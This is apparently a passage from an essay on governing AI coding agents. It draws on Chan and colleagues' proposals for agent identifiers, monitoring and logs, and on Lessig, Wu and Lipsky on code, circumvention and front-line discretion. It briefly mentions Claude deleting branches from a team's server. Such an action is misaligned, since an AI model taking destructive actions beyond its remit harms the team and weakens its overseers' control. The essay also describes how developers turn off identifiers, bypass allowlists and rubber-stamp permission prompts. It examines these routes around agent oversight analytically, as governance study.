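When an agent uses a developer's login, the other system identifies only the developer. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues discuss three measures to make agents more visible: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also proposes shared systems outside the agent that could, for example, link it to a responsible person, certify its properties, report incidents or reverse its actions. The paper compares these systems with the protocols that make it safe to send a password over the internet.

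When Claude began deleting branches from a team's server, an identifier could have allowed the server to detect that an agent was acting for a particular developer and require a person's confirmation. The employer wouldn't have needed to know about the agent beforehand, so identifiers are one of the few proposals that could help with shadow AI.

An identifier would help only if the agent presented it. Someone hiding an agent from their employer, or using one to steal data, would turn the identifier off, and an agent that works through the user's own browser can look much like the user. For agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues look to other parties, such as the companies that supply computing power or online tools, for some of the missing information. Services could also refuse certain requests that lack an identifier. That might work for software tools, which already log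 in with keys and tokens. A website that has to admit ordinary people has no such easy test, and checking everyone's identity would reduce its users' privacy.

### Code and front-line workers

Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) helps explain why the people formally responsible for a system often don't control it. The legal scholar argued that behavior is regulated by law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means software. For example, a law against public storage buckets would punish people after a leak, while AWS's lock on public access stops them from creating such a bucket by accident, whether or not they know about the lock. Lessig wanted people to treat such design choices as a form of regulation and ask who makes them.

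Developers are the people best able to get around limits set in software. The legal scholar Tim Wu argued in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003) that people use code to avoid legal rules, as the makers of file-sharing programs did with copyright. A developer who installs OpenClaw through npm, bypassing a company's list of permitted programs, avoids a company rule in a similar way. Still, most people who loosened Claude Code's permissions used options that Anthropic had written, and an administrator can remove many of those options. Software that runs on someone else's servers is also harder to get around. A written limit cannot block anything by itself, and in the Pentagon dispute Anthropic could not see whether the military was respecting its contract terms.

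In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied front-line public employees such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have too many cases, too little time and rules that don't fit every situation, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy the public experiences, whatever the legislature intended. Similarly, if an employer requires a person to approve every risky command but its developers approve nearly everything without reading it, its policy in practice is to let the agent proceed.

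Lipsky wrote about officials with power over citizens, but a developer approving a shell command has no client in front of them. Software may also take away the discretion he described. Bovens and Zouridis argued in 2002 that computer systems had moved many decisions in large public agencies from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. Anthropic's classifier has similarly moved decisions about permission prompts from developers to the people who design the classifier.

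Lipsky's explanation depends on people having more decisions to make than time to make them, not on their having clients. The code reviewers at the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied were also short of time in this way. Developers also keep some discretion that a classifier can't take over. They choose the task, connect the accounts and decide whether to tell anyone that they are using an agent.
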